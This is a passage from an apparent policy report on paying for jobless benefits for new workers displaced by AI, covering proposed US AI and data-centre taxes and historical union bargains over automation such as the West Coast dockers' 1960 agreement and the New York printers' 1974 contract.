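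The strength of that reason depends on the state. In California, the ten juniors would draw about $90,000 in benefits over 20 weeks, but moving from the lowest tax rate to the highest would add only about $9,900 a year to the firm's tax bill for its 30 remaining staff. A firm already on the highest rate pays nothing extra for another layoff. Other employers cover what the firm doesn't repay.

A state could instead tax firms whose headcount falls, which would cover hiring freezes. But it would also tax a restaurant that had lost its customers, and firms might hesitate to create posts that they would later have to pay to close. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers among the options for lawmakers, but a tax on layoffs alone would make a hiring freeze even more attractive. Charging all employers the same amount to help new entrants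 looks simpler, and no firm could avoid the charge by freezing its hiring.

### Who bears a tax that employers pay

The person or firm that sends a tax to the government may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the way the burden is divided the incidence of the tax. Suppose a junior accountant's work is worth $50,000 a year to every firm in a city, and competition for staff makes them all pay that much. The state then charges every employer $1,000 per junior. The work is still worth $50,000, so the firms offer $49,000. If most juniors accept, they bear the tax although the firms pay it. If many would rather do something else, the firms have to raise their offers and share the cost.

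The extra tax after a layoff works differently, because competing firms don't pay it. If the accountancy firm cut its wages to recover the $19,200, its staff could move to a rival, so its owners or clients probably bear most of that cost. Employers also can't cut the pay of someone already on the minimum wage, and may hire fewer beginners instead.

Over several years, then, it may matter little whether the law charges employers or workers. It matters more in the short run, because a new charge on employers doesn't immediately change wages already agreed. Workers' contributions also appear on their payslips, which may make them feel entitled to the benefit, but high earners who never expect to claim it may resent paying.

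### Contributions or general taxes

A jobseeker's allowance for new entrants would cost $7.9 billion a year, or about $60 a job if spread over, say, 130 million private-sector jobs. Congress could raise that money by keeping the federal unemployment tax rate at 0.6% and lifting the federal wage base from $7,000 to about $17,000. EY notes that the base has not changed since 1983, and prices have more than tripled since then, so even the higher base would be worth less than $7,000 was in 1983.

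General taxation draws on more people than payroll contributions do, including investors and pensioners, and takes more from those on high incomes. But heavy job losses would reduce the revenue from general taxation too, because about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to figures that Ramzanali cites.

Replacing the ten juniors with AI could reduce that revenue. On their combined wages of $500,000, the federal government collects $76,500 in payroll taxes and about $38,000 in income tax, if they are single and have no other income. If the whole $500,000 became company profit instead, corporation tax at the full 21% would bring in $105,000, nearly as much. But large technology companies pay much lower rates. Ramzanali reports effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 2.4% for Microsoft. At 7.9%, the government would collect $39,500. If the money went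 to a loss-making AI company, it would collect no corporation tax.

This is a good argument for taxing profits and investment gains more effectively, whichever technology they come from. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that economists at Brookings and the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) both recommend broader taxes on capital. ITEP would tax more of the wealth from AI as it builds up or when heirs receive it. Such taxes don't require a definition of AI, but capital can move abroad more easily than workers. Growiec and colleagues think these taxes would often need international cooperation.

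### Do taxes favour machines over people?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued in 2020 that the American tax code encourages too much automation because it taxes capital more lightly than labour. A junior employee earning $50,000 costs her employer $53,825, including the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. If software can do the same work for $52,000 a year, the firm saves money by buying it, even though she would have been cheaper without the tax. A tax on automation could remove that advantage, as could a lower payroll tax on beginners, which would be easier to administer but would cost the government money.

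The Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes special taxes on AI, disagrees that the tax code favours automation. Firms can deduct wages in full, but have usually had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. A 2025 law lets them deduct short-lived equipment at once, but most long-lived assets are still treated less favourably than wages. This is a fair point about deductions, but payroll taxes still apply only to people. How much these taxes distort the firm's choice depends on whether the firm or its workers bear them. If juniors accept $46,450 because of the tax, the firm pays about $50,000 in total and has no tax reason to prefer the software.

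In a 2022 model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, a government should tax robots only while the generation whose jobs robots can do is still working. Those workers are too far into their careers to change occupation easily, and the tax supports their wages by slowing the adoption of robots. Younger people can choose other work, so once the older generation retires, the tax only makes production more expensive.

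For AI, this suggests a temporary tax. Someone who finished an accountancy degree just as firms stopped hiring has already trained for an occupation, while a 12-year-old still has time to choose one. But the child can adapt only if she can tell which occupations will last, and past forecasts have been poor.

### The plans in Congress

Lawmakers proposed several ways to tax AI in the summer of 2026.

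| Plan and sponsor | What the government would collect | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, Representative Greg Casar | 2% of the value of AI tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more, and higher rates when unemployment rises | Introduced in the House on 6 August |
| Data centre tax, Senator Ron Wyden | A low single-digit percentage of data centres' gross receipts | Staff proposal of August, with draft text promised for the autumn |
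| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, Senator Mark Warner | Tax that AI data centres now postpone through immediate deductions | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, Representative Andrea Salinas | One cent per kilowatt-hour of data centres' electricity | Introduced in the House in August |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, Senator Bernie Sanders | A one-off 50% tax that would give the public shares in AI companies | Proposed in June |

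Casar's bill, which would tax AI tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process), has the most direct link to jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a Work Protection Administration that would use the tax revenue to create jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. The official record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists two committees that have to consider the bill. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less. Like the triggers for extra weeks of UI, the higher rates for unemployment above that level would probably not take effect during a hiring freeze that hurts mainly beginners.

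A 3% revenue tax would have to cover $263 billion in AI sales to pay for the $7.9 billion jobseeker's allowance. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, less than a quarter of the allowance's cost, and would spend it on programs such as public lands and affordable housing.

Wyden's plan would also end several tax breaks for new data centres. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) says his priority for the money is to help people harmed by AI. His bill on UI benefits is separate.

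Wyden and Warner both want to end immediate deductions for data centres, but this would mostly change when companies pay tax. If a company buys $100 million of servers, deducting the full cost at once saves it $21 million in tax that year. Deducting it evenly over five years saves the same total, at $4.2 million a year. The government would collect $16.8 million more in the first year and $16.8 million less over the next four. The Tax Foundation makes this point against both plans, and it is a good reason not to rely on the measure to fund a permanent benefit.

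Sanders would spread the money much more thinly. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* applies the tax to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts, and has the fund pay out 5% of its market value as a dividend. If the fund held $1 trillion of shares, it would pay out $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. That would pay for the jobseeker's allowance six times over. But the dividend would grow if AI companies became far more valuable, which is when people would most need it.

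Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November, and the Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* predicts that several new tax issues will come up as a result. Democratic control improves the bills' chances of a hearing, but a Republican president can still veto whatever passes.

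### Defining AI, slowing it and driving it abroad

AI companies already count tokens to charge their customers, as Casar points out in The American Prospect, so tokens look easy to tax. But a company that runs its own model has no customer to charge. Casar's bill would tax firms that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to cut workforce costs. Officials would then have to determine why a firm had cut its staff, as they would for a separate AI benefit.

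Wyden's staff propose a simpler method for the largest data centres. When a company uses its own data centre for its own AI service, the government would estimate its receipts by adding up the running costs, part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, and a normal profit. At a 2% rate, a company with estimated receipts of $1.1 billion would owe $22 million, even if it had sold nothing to outside customers.

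*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that a tax on computing power ignores AI's economic benefits. How strong this objection is depends on the rate. An accountancy firm that spends $20,000 a year on AI would pay at most $600 more under a 3% tax, which would hardly change its plans. A rate high enough to save junior jobs could also stop firms from adopting useful tools. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, want lawmakers to decide first what they are trying to accomplish. The choice matters because a tax that deters firms from buying AI can't raise much money from them.

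Economists also disagree with some politicians about which users to tax. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood would distinguish AI services sold to final users from AI that firms use to produce something else. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription doesn't change how firms work, but a tax on an accountant's software can push her towards slower methods and raise her clients' costs. Tom Steyer's campaign instead proposed taxing large-scale corporate use and not consumers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. His version has the political advantage of charging firms that might replace staff, though their customers could end up paying.

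The risk of companies moving abroad depends on what the government taxes. A data centre can serve American customers from another country, and Wyden's staff admit that they need to do more work on this risk. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to escape, because it would apply wherever the servers were. In the longer term, Growiec and colleagues expect income to go increasingly to the owners of scarcer things, such as chips and robots, as AI becomes abundant, so a token tax would raise a shrinking share of national income. Taxes on that hardware, or on capital in general, would be a more lasting source of revenue.

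### What AI companies have offered

Some AI executives have said their industry should pay. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, with the government redistributing the proceeds, and said this was not in his economic interest. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Bloomberg Tax reports that OpenAI suggested in a policy paper higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labour.

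These ideas would cost the companies very different amounts. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Raising the rate of that tax would cost them nothing until they made a profit, while a 3% tax on revenue would cost a company $1.5 billion in the first year if it had $50 billion in sales.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told Osmonbekov whether it supported the taxes and public-ownership plans in Congress. Anthropic has committed $150 million to Claude Corps, about 2% of the yearly cost of a jobseeker's allowance for new entrants. A company can also end a voluntary scheme when it is short of money.

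## Did better-placed workers seek protection before earlier disruptions?

Some workers with bargaining power did seek protection before disruption. Dockers on the American West Coast made a deal over new machinery in 1960, when few ships carried containers, and American car workers began campaigning for a guaranteed wage in 1954, partly because they expected automation to destroy jobs. New York's printers won their best-known guarantee only in 1974, after managers had published a newspaper without them. Nearly all the American deals protected people who already had the job, and employers then cut posts by not hiring anyone new.

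### The West Coast dockers

Machines had been reducing dock work for years before the dockers made their deal. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, which draws on a book co-written by a union official, reports that unloading a ship's sugar took 6,650 hours of labour when it came in sacks and 1,000 after it began to travel loose in 1942. Containers later cut the work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. According to *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman 2000), a history of New York's unions, the first commercial container service started in 1956, and ten years later containers still carried only 3% of general cargo in the port of New York. The dockers therefore acted after the first losses and before the largest ones.

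The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) gave up rules that had kept work gangs large and loads small. Its agreement with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association, the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), allowed employers to "change methods of work" and "utilize labor-saving devices". In return, they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The main benefit promised was a minimum weekly wage "for all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition".

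The word "present" excluded anyone who registered later, and "minus attrition" meant the protected group would shrink as men died or retired. The guarantee also applied only when new methods had reduced the work, not when trade had slumped.

The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) reprints an explanation written jointly by the dockers' union and the employers. They had stopped registering new men in 1958 to prepare for the deal, which ruled out layoffs. The average docker was well over 45, and about 4% of the workforce died or retired each year. At that rate, 1,000 men at the start of 1961 would have shrunk to about 800 by the middle of 1966, so employers could eliminate a fifth of the work without dismissing anyone if they hired nobody new. A docker could speed this up by retiring at 62 on $220 a month, or he could work until 65 and collect the same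 money as a lump sum of $7,920. If hours still ran short, the fund would top up his weekly earnings to 35 hours' pay, which was $111.65 in 1963.

Only some dockworkers had these rights. Wikipedia's *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* describes three classes of worker. A men were fully registered union members with first choice of work and full benefits. B men were partly registered and took the jobs that A men left. They had the ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but no claim on the new fund. Casuals worked only on the busiest days and had no benefits. If machines reduced the work, B men and casuals would lose their jobs first.

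*B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) gives the harshest account of this system. Weir, an opponent of the union's president, Harry Bridges, writes that B men did the dirtiest and heaviest work, in the ships' holds, and paid union dues without having a vote. At meetings of the San Francisco branch they had to sit in a separate section of the balcony. The cargo they handled helped pay for a fund from which they got nothing. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 of them, over 80% of whom were black, after secret trials in which the men never learned the charges.

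The union had reasons for treating existing members and later recruits differently. Of the $5 million a year, $2 million paid existing members for giving up the old work rules they had won. Men who registered later could not claim this part because, in the joint explanation, "they were not party to the bargain on the working rules". The union also meant to keep up the hours of everyone who remained by limiting the number of new men. Early retirement left more work for younger dockers, which the union called "seniority in reverse". Members had plenty of chance to object, since the union discussed the deal in caucuses, conferences and branch meetings along the whole coast, according to Labor Arts' *Debating Modernization and Mechanization Agreement, circa 1959*.

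These reasons are a fair defence of excluding a man who started in 1962, because he had given up nothing. They are weaker for the B men. By Weir's account, the 82 who lost their jobs in 1963 had been on the docks for four years, so they were already there when the union sold the rules, and they had no vote on the sale. Weir also reports that 42% of A men voted against renewing the agreement in 1966, and thinks it would have failed if B men could have voted. His prediction is a guess, but B men clearly had less reason than A men to like the deal.

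East Coast dockers had a different union, which at first resisted smaller gangs. After a strike in 1964 it accepted them in stages. In return, employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to every docker who regularly reported for work, and covered the cost with a charge on each ton of cargo. The port of New York had more than 35,000 registered dockers in 1954 and 21,600 dockers and checkers in 1970. By 1989 about 8,000 were moving 50% more goods than the 35,000 had in 1954. Freeman calls the economic security of that generation of dockers and printers "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but finds that New York's unions generally couldn't save those jobs for the next generation.

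### The printers

Newspaper printers had unusual bargaining power, because a paper that missed a day's printing could never sell that day's edition. In New York their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, had an effective veto over new machines. When publishers pressed in the early 1960s to use punched tape, which let typesetting machines run with less labour, the printers went on strike. The dispute closed the city's main papers for 114 days. The 1963 settlement set strict limits on the tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave printers a share of the savings.

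The printers therefore had some protection eleven years before their famous contract. Time's *Another Blackout in New York* adds that the Times had promised them that jobs would disappear only as people quit or retired. The journalists' union, the Newspaper Guild, struck for similar rights in 1965 but failed to win a veto. Its leaders feared that the stronger printers would take the jobs that came with the new machines. Protecting one group could thus harm colleagues in the same building as well as outsiders.

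By 1974 the printers' position was much weaker. When they began a slowdown at the Daily News, managers produced the paper without them. After an eighteen-day lockout, the union signed an eleven-year contract with the News and the Times that gave the publishers an unlimited right to automate. In return, every printer with a steady job and every regular substitute got a job for life. This guarantee covered 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The publishers also offered $2,500 to anyone who retired and gave each printer six months' paid leave. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

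The lopsided vote makes sense because the people who would lose most could not take part. In a Vanity Fair article quoted in History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike*, Scott Sherman says the guarantee kept current members in work but made it hard for the union to bring younger printers into the trade. The Times set its last page on the old machines in July 1978.

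The Washington Post signed a similar contract in the same year. According to APWU's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), an article in the American postal workers' union magazine, the Post had about 1,000 printers for some 700 full positions and had already converted some sections to the new process. When the union signed, about a fifth of the printers with permanent positions took a payment to leave, which left roughly 800. By October 1980, after further offers, about 500 remained, all retrained to paste up strips of film. The last of them accepted severance soon after a later agreement expired at the end of 2000.

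The Post halved its printing staff in six years under a lifetime job guarantee. If it had hired 10 school-leavers a year to replace some of the 500 printers who left, 60 young people would have learned the trade, though the trade had poor prospects. The printers' deal harmed beginners less than it appears to, because the machines would have removed most of those jobs anyway, but it did deprive beginners of a share of the compensation.

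### The car workers' guaranteed wage

The United Automobile Workers (UAW) campaigned for protection when the technology was newer. In November 1954 about 1,100 delegates met in Detroit and agreed to demand a guaranteed annual wage, which would require a company to maintain the income of anyone it laid off. The United Automobile Worker (1954), the union's newspaper, ran an article arguing that automation made this a "must". If a company had to pay laid-off workers anyway, it would have a reason to bring in machines when sales were growing and it could move people to other work. It would also have less reason to build an automated plant in another town and staff it with new recruits, which the union thought companies preferred to do.

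Although the unions' campaign was an early response to automation, it came late as a response to layoffs. Time's *Labor's 1954 Battle Cry* (1954) reports that unions had discussed the idea for years but showed little enthusiasm "while jobs were plentiful and overtime commonplace". They began to push for it when nearly 4 million Americans were out of work. Car workers also had an older problem in mind, because plants regularly closed to prepare for new models and left their staff unpaid.

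The union planned to give more protection to members who had worked longer. Its demands called for "regular, full-time, year-round employment for all seniority workers", and each two weeks of work would earn one week of guaranteed income, up to 52. Six months in the plant would have earned a worker 13 weeks of cover, and the full amount would have taken two years. If the fund ran low, a formula would stop the most recent recruits from using up the money. Companies laid off their newest workers first, so the fund might otherwise have been empty when older members needed it. The union also wanted companies to give laid-off car workers priority over new applicants.

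The 1955 settlement with Ford was much smaller than the union's demand. According to Borden's *Ford-UAW SUB Agreement*, Ford first offered interest-free loans to workers who owned company stock. It then agreed to pay a trust fund five cents for each hour worked. The fund would give a laid-off worker $25 a week for up to 26 weeks on top of state unemployment insurance (UI), for a total of about 65% of normal pay. Five cents an hour is about $100 a year for a full-time worker, and a full claim cost $650, so a year's contributions could cover full claims for roughly one worker in six or seven. Other car companies soon followed, and by the late 1960s Ford's scheme paid up to 95% of take-home pay for a year.

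The scheme was built on unemployment insurance (UI), so the union had an interest in making UI more generous. Its newspaper promised that the two main union federations, the AFL and the CIO, would make "a determined drive" for higher state benefits that winter, and noted that this would reduce employers' required contributions. Higher state benefits would also have helped workers in non-union shops, but not people who had never worked.

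### The jobs banks of 1984

Thirty years later the same union feared that robots would replace its members. Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, describes the union's bargain with General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler. The companies could automate in exchange for setting up "jobs banks", in which workers who would have been laid off kept their pay and benefits. These workers might do community service, take classes or wait in the factory until a post opened. The companies expected sales to grow and thought most of them would soon be back on the line.

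GM's contract covered workers with at least one year's seniority, according to the Association for Talent Development, a professional body for company trainers. It protected them against new technology, greater efficiency, plant mergers and the transfer of work, but not against a fall in sales. GM committed $1 billion over six years, enough for about 4,000 workers a year. When GM closed a plant in Detroit in 1988, its workers went into the programme instead of losing their jobs, according to a court opinion by Feikens.

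The union wanted limits on buying parts from outside suppliers but did not get them. GM's president said afterwards, "We certainly maintain the management rights on outsourcing." *Killing Jobs with "Cooperation"* describes a leaked GM memo from October 1983, before the talks, that listed more outsourcing and the end of local work rules among the company's aims. A company that couldn't lay off its own staff could still shrink by not replacing workers who left and by buying from firms that had no such agreement.

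The jobs banks came late by most measures. GM had cut 250,000 jobs between the late 1970s and 1999, according to White (1999), in *United Auto Workers reaches deal with General Motors*, an article on a socialist website hostile to the union's leaders. Some of those cuts must have come before 1984, though much of the robots' effect was probably still ahead. White also describes a clause in the 1999 contract that made room for some newcomers even as the workforce shrank. Once employment at a plant fell to between 80 and 90% of an agreed level, GM had to replace one of every two jobs lost, and below 80% it had to replace all of them. If the level was 1,000, a plant could go from 900 workers to 800 only if 200 people left and it hired 100.

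### When unions sought more than their members' jobs

The best American example of an early deal that let beginners in is the one New York's construction electricians made. They had plenty of work in 1961, when their leader, Harry Van Arsdale, threatened a strike for a four-hour day. He had argued for years that shorter hours were the answer to automation. After an eight-day strike in January 1962, the electricians won a 25-hour week, though with overtime they still worked at least 30 hours. To help contractors pay for it, the union loosened its limits on apprentices, who earned less than qualified electricians. It took on 1,020 that year, including more than 200 black and Puerto Rican trainees, in a trade that had mostly admitted electricians' sons.

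Critics said the shorter week was a disguised pay rise, and the city's mediator found that it created fewer jobs than expected. Beginners also gained partly because they were cheap to employ. Even so, the case is a counterexample to both parts of the usual story, because secure workers acted before they were in trouble and their union admitted more newcomers as part of the bargain. Freeman reports that no other New York union matched it.

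Union federations have also asked for help for workers outside their ranks. Facing new machinery in the early 1950s, the CIO said it had never tried to stop technical progress. It asked for a say in how companies introduced the machinery and for "the welfare of those who lose jobs through no fault of their own". This demand covered anyone who lost a job, whether or not they belonged to a union. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) quotes the CIO in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* to support his plan for unions to run unemployment benefits, so he has a reason to present it favourably. In 1955 the AFL proposed a single national unemployment insurance system to replace the separate state systems, though little came of it.

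Unions sought help for workers displaced by imports, including non-members, well before imports did most of their damage. David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, proposed it in 1954. The AFL-CIO later made it a condition of supporting President Kennedy's 1962 trade bill, and Congress included it as Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers could qualify without belonging to a union, but the programme was weak. Officials approved no group of workers until 1969, and, like UI, it did nothing for people who had never been hired.

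Surveys can show whether ordinary members share such aims. In 2019 nearly 50,000 GM workers went on strike for 40 days, partly because the company paid temporary workers much less than permanent staff for the same jobs (The Intercept, 2019). Michigan State University's *2019 General Motors Strike* reports a survey of about 1,550 strikers at two union branches in Lansing. They strongly agreed that they were striking over wages, health care and the conditions of temporary workers. Many permanent workers said temporary staff deserved better treatment.

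A later analysis of the same strikers found limits to this support. FAOS's *Solidarity with atypical workers?* (2023), a summary from a Danish research centre, reports that permanent workers with long service felt less solidarity with temporary workers. The union's deal with GM passed with 57% in favour, but members who felt more solidarity were less likely to vote for it, and permanent workers who voted yes tended to do so for their own material benefit. The researchers conclude that insiders strike and vote in their own interest, though the most sympathetic members may have opposed the deal because they thought it did too little for temporary staff.

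The survey shows that better-placed workers can care about worse-placed ones, but it probably overstates how much, because strikers filled it in at their union halls during the dispute. Permanent workers also had a selfish reason to object to cheap temporary staff who could replace them. And they saw the temporary workers every day, whereas they don't know the people GM will not hire in three years' time. The survey also covered only two branches. Tapia, Ibsen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Tale of Two Locals* that about 75% of voters at one branch accepted the deal and about 59% at the other rejected it, and link the difference partly to how many members had transferred from other plants.

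### Sweden's job security councils

In Sweden, white-collar employees arranged a permanent scheme to help laid-off workers three decades before manual workers had a full equivalent. *Factsheet for measure SE-1974-43/2484* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a job security council as a non-profit foundation that helps people who have lost their jobs in a collective redundancy find new ones and advises employers and unions. Employers' and employees' organisations founded TRR, the council for private-sector white-collar staff, in 1974. TSL, the council for private-sector blue-collar workers, took on this role in 2004. It now reaches most of those who lose their jobs for economic reasons, according to *Research Report No.179* from JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute.

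Blue-collar workers had some protection in the meantime. Employers and the blue-collar federation set up a fund for severance pay in 1964, ten years before TRR, according to a timeline by the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, the main employers' body. An earlier version of TSL, dating from 1983, paid for measures to prevent unemployment. Blue-collar workers therefore had financial support earlier than white-collar workers, but got help with finding a new job later.

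Employers pay about 0.3% of payroll to the councils, and the unions count this as part of the year's pay rise, according to *The Swedish Job Security Councils* by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD. So employees in effect all give up a little pay for the cover before anyone knows who will lose their job. A firm with 1,000 staff earning an average of 400,000 kronor would pay 1.2 million kronor a year. If ten of them lost their jobs that year, the council would have 120,000 kronor to spend on each.

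Sweden is the strongest evidence that some better-placed workers seek protection in advance. Its job security councils also cover people hired after the scheme began. A Swedish office worker hired in 1990 could get help if she lost her job in 2000, whereas a West Coast docker who registered in 1961 had no claim on the wage guarantee. But the councils help people whose employers make them redundant, so they don't cover a graduate who never gets a first job offer.

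### How early, and for whom

| Case | When protection came | Who had it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast dockers, 1960 | After some mechanisation, before most containers | Fully registered men of 1960 | B men, casuals and later recruits |
| East Coast dockers, 1964 | Early in the spread of containers | Men who regularly reported for work | Occasional workers and most would-be recruits |
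| Car workers, 1954–55 | In a slump, before much of the automation | Members with seniority, under the union's plan | New recruits and applicants |
| New York electricians, 1962 | While work was plentiful | Members and about 1,000 new apprentices | Other trades |
| New York printers, 1963 and 1974 | Partly in advance, and fully when the machines were ready | Permanent printers and regular substitutes | Young people who wanted to enter the trade |
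| Car industry jobs banks, 1984 | After large job cuts had begun | Workers with at least a year's seniority | Newer staff and future recruits |
| Swedish white-collar staff, 1974 | As a standing scheme | Staff whose employers make them redundant | People who have never had a job |

The record suggests that better-placed workers sought protection early, but only for union members. Even the printers had bargained over automation for more than a decade before 1974. The latest deals also gave employers the most freedom, presumably because the workers had less bargaining power by then. In 1960, dockers could still have obstructed the new methods port by port, so employers paid $29 million for their cooperation. By the time of the 1974 deal, the Daily News had already published without its printers.

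Early protection often left beginners out because jobs were cut by attrition, meaning that workers who left were not replaced. German factories shrank in the same way when robots arrived. With longer notice, more jobs can disappear this way without hurting any union member, so a union that bargains early can make a hiring freeze more complete. The electricians avoided a freeze by sharing out the hours, which they could do because building work was not shrinking.

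None of this shows that beginners would have done better without the agreements. Employers free to lay people off would still have hired few replacements, and the laid-off men would have competed with beginners for other jobs. The fairer complaint is that unions and employers split the gains from the machines and gave newcomers no share.

### The cases that nobody remembers

All these agreements are famous because they were unusual, so they can't show how often better-placed workers act early. Suppose 100 groups of well-placed workers face a new technology, and five negotiate in advance while the rest do nothing. The five leave contracts, strikes and votes for historians to write about, and the other 95 leave hardly any documents. A reader who knew only the five would conclude that bargaining in advance was normal. The sample also overrepresents workers whose refusal could stop a port, a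 newspaper or an assembly line.

In 1945, New York's elevator operators could bring the city to a halt by walking out. Between 1950 and 1970, self-service elevators cut the number of operators from over 24,000 to about 11,000. Their union won some severance pay, pensions and retraining but couldn't stop the cuts. Telephone workers barely resisted new equipment, because the phone network was growing so fast that operators could find other jobs in it.

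Early or militant action could also fail. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company told its 1,400 Brooklyn workers that it was moving to Virginia. The threat was relocation, not automation, but the union faced the same choice. It agreed to severance, early retirement and moving expenses, then kept campaigning against the move. The company refused to put the terms in a contract unless the campaign stopped, and workers occupied the plant. The company then withdrew the offer and transferred 18 production workers. Six months after the closure, 74% of the members the union surveyed were still out of work.

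These cases suggest that early protection is less common than the famous deals imply. The focus on famous deals matters less for the finding about newcomers. Freeman looked at five groups of New York workers, including garment workers whose union held down wages to keep jobs in the city. Across the groups, unions had some success in protecting their members and much less in preserving jobs for the next generation.

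But his evidence on timing suggests that most better-placed workers did not seek protection early. New York's unions were strongest in the late 1960s, when unemployment in the city fell to 3.1%, and most of their members saw no need for new protection then. Those who did, he writes, "were generally those who faced imminent crisis".

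## Why might secure workers not push for protection in advance?

A worker with a safe, well-paid job usually pays more into a shared safety net than she can expect to get back, so she has little reason to campaign for one. She may also be able to protect herself more cheaply through her union or employer. Americans became much more likely to favour welfare spending after losing a job, and their support fell again once they found another. Yet secure workers don't generally oppose protection, and in a 1996 European survey most of them wanted governments to guarantee school-leavers a job or training.

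### What a shared scheme costs a secure worker

Suppose a company employs fifty senior staff at $120,000 a year and fifty juniors at $50,000. Each senior has a 1% chance of losing their job this year, and each junior has a 10% chance. A fund pays $20,000 to anyone who loses their job. On average, it will pay five claims from juniors and half a claim from seniors, for a total of $110,000. A flat tax of about 1.3% on the company's $8.5 million payroll would cover this.

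A senior worker pays about $1,550 and gets back $200 on average, while a junior worker pays about $650 and gets back $2,000. As a group, the senior workers transfer about $68,000 a year to the junior workers.

A senior's risk would have to be much higher for her to break even, because extra claims from seniors also raise the tax. If the juniors' risk stayed the same, she would break even at a risk of 24%. The fund would then pay 17 claims, the tax would be 4%, and she would pay $4,800 for cover worth the same amount on average.

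These sums treat a dollar as equally useful in good times and bad, but to people who buy insurance, a dollar is more useful in bad times. Economists measure this dislike of risk with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 2, halving a person's income makes an extra dollar four times as useful to her, and if it is 3, eight times. Suppose that losing her job would leave the senior with $60,000 for the year. With a coefficient of 2 she would pay up to about $590 for the cover, and with 3 up to about $1,010. Both are below the price, and she would need a coefficient of nearly 4 to want the scheme for her own sake. But if losing her job would leave her with only $30,000, the cover would be worth about $1,800 to her with a coefficient of 2, which is more than the price. So a senior with a big mortgage and no savings might back the scheme while a colleague on the same salary opposed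 it.

A senior who dislikes risk would also want the scheme at a much lower chance of losing her job. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and $60,000 left after a job loss, she would want it once that chance passed about 3.3%, rather than 24%.

Linking benefits to earnings also makes the scheme more attractive to senior workers. If the fund paid 40% of former pay, a junior would still get $20,000 but a senior would get $48,000. Another option is to charge everyone the same amount, which is roughly what states do when they tax only the first few thousand dollars of pay.

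| | $20,000 benefit, flat tax | 40% of former pay, flat tax | $20,000 benefit, equal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior pays | $1,550 | $1,750 | $1,100 |
| Senior gets back on average | $200 | $480 | $200 |
| Junior pays | $650 | $730 | $1,100 |
| Junior gets back on average | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Risk at which a senior breaks even | 24% | 10% | 10% |

Linking the benefit to earnings hardly reduces the senior's average loss, but it gives her more cover for her money. With a coefficient of 2, she values the flat benefit at about 38% of its price and the earnings-linked benefit at about 60%.

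Whichever design the company chose, the senior workers would do better with their own fund, which could give them the $20,000 cover for $200 each. Most American union deals over automation protected only existing members, and by this arithmetic it made sense for members to want that.

### When low pay and high risk fall on the same people

Moene and Wallerstein (2001), in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, apply similar reasoning in a model of voting. In the model, wage earners may lose their jobs, high earners never do, and a flat tax pays for benefits. The wage earners have the deciding vote, and when pay becomes more unequal, they want less generous benefits for people out of work.

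Suppose the typical wage falls from $50,000 to $45,000 while higher salaries rise enough to keep average pay the same. A worker on the typical wage now pays a smaller share of the cost of any benefit, which gives her a reason to want more of it. But she also has less money to spare for insuring against a misfortune that may never happen. Moene and Wallerstein assume a coefficient of risk aversion above 1, in line with the estimates they cite, and under that assumption the second effect is larger, so she wants less insurance. If the benefits went mainly to people in work, greater inequality would increase support for them instead.

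Among 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995, those with more unequal earnings spent less on insurance against losing one's income, which fits the model. *Earnings Inequality and Welfare Spending*, a later paper by the same two political economists, finds this pattern for unemployment insurance, sickness pay and disability benefits, but hardly at all for pensions, health care or family benefits. These comparisons can't show that inequality caused the lower spending, because strong unions, for example, could both narrow pay gaps and win better benefits.

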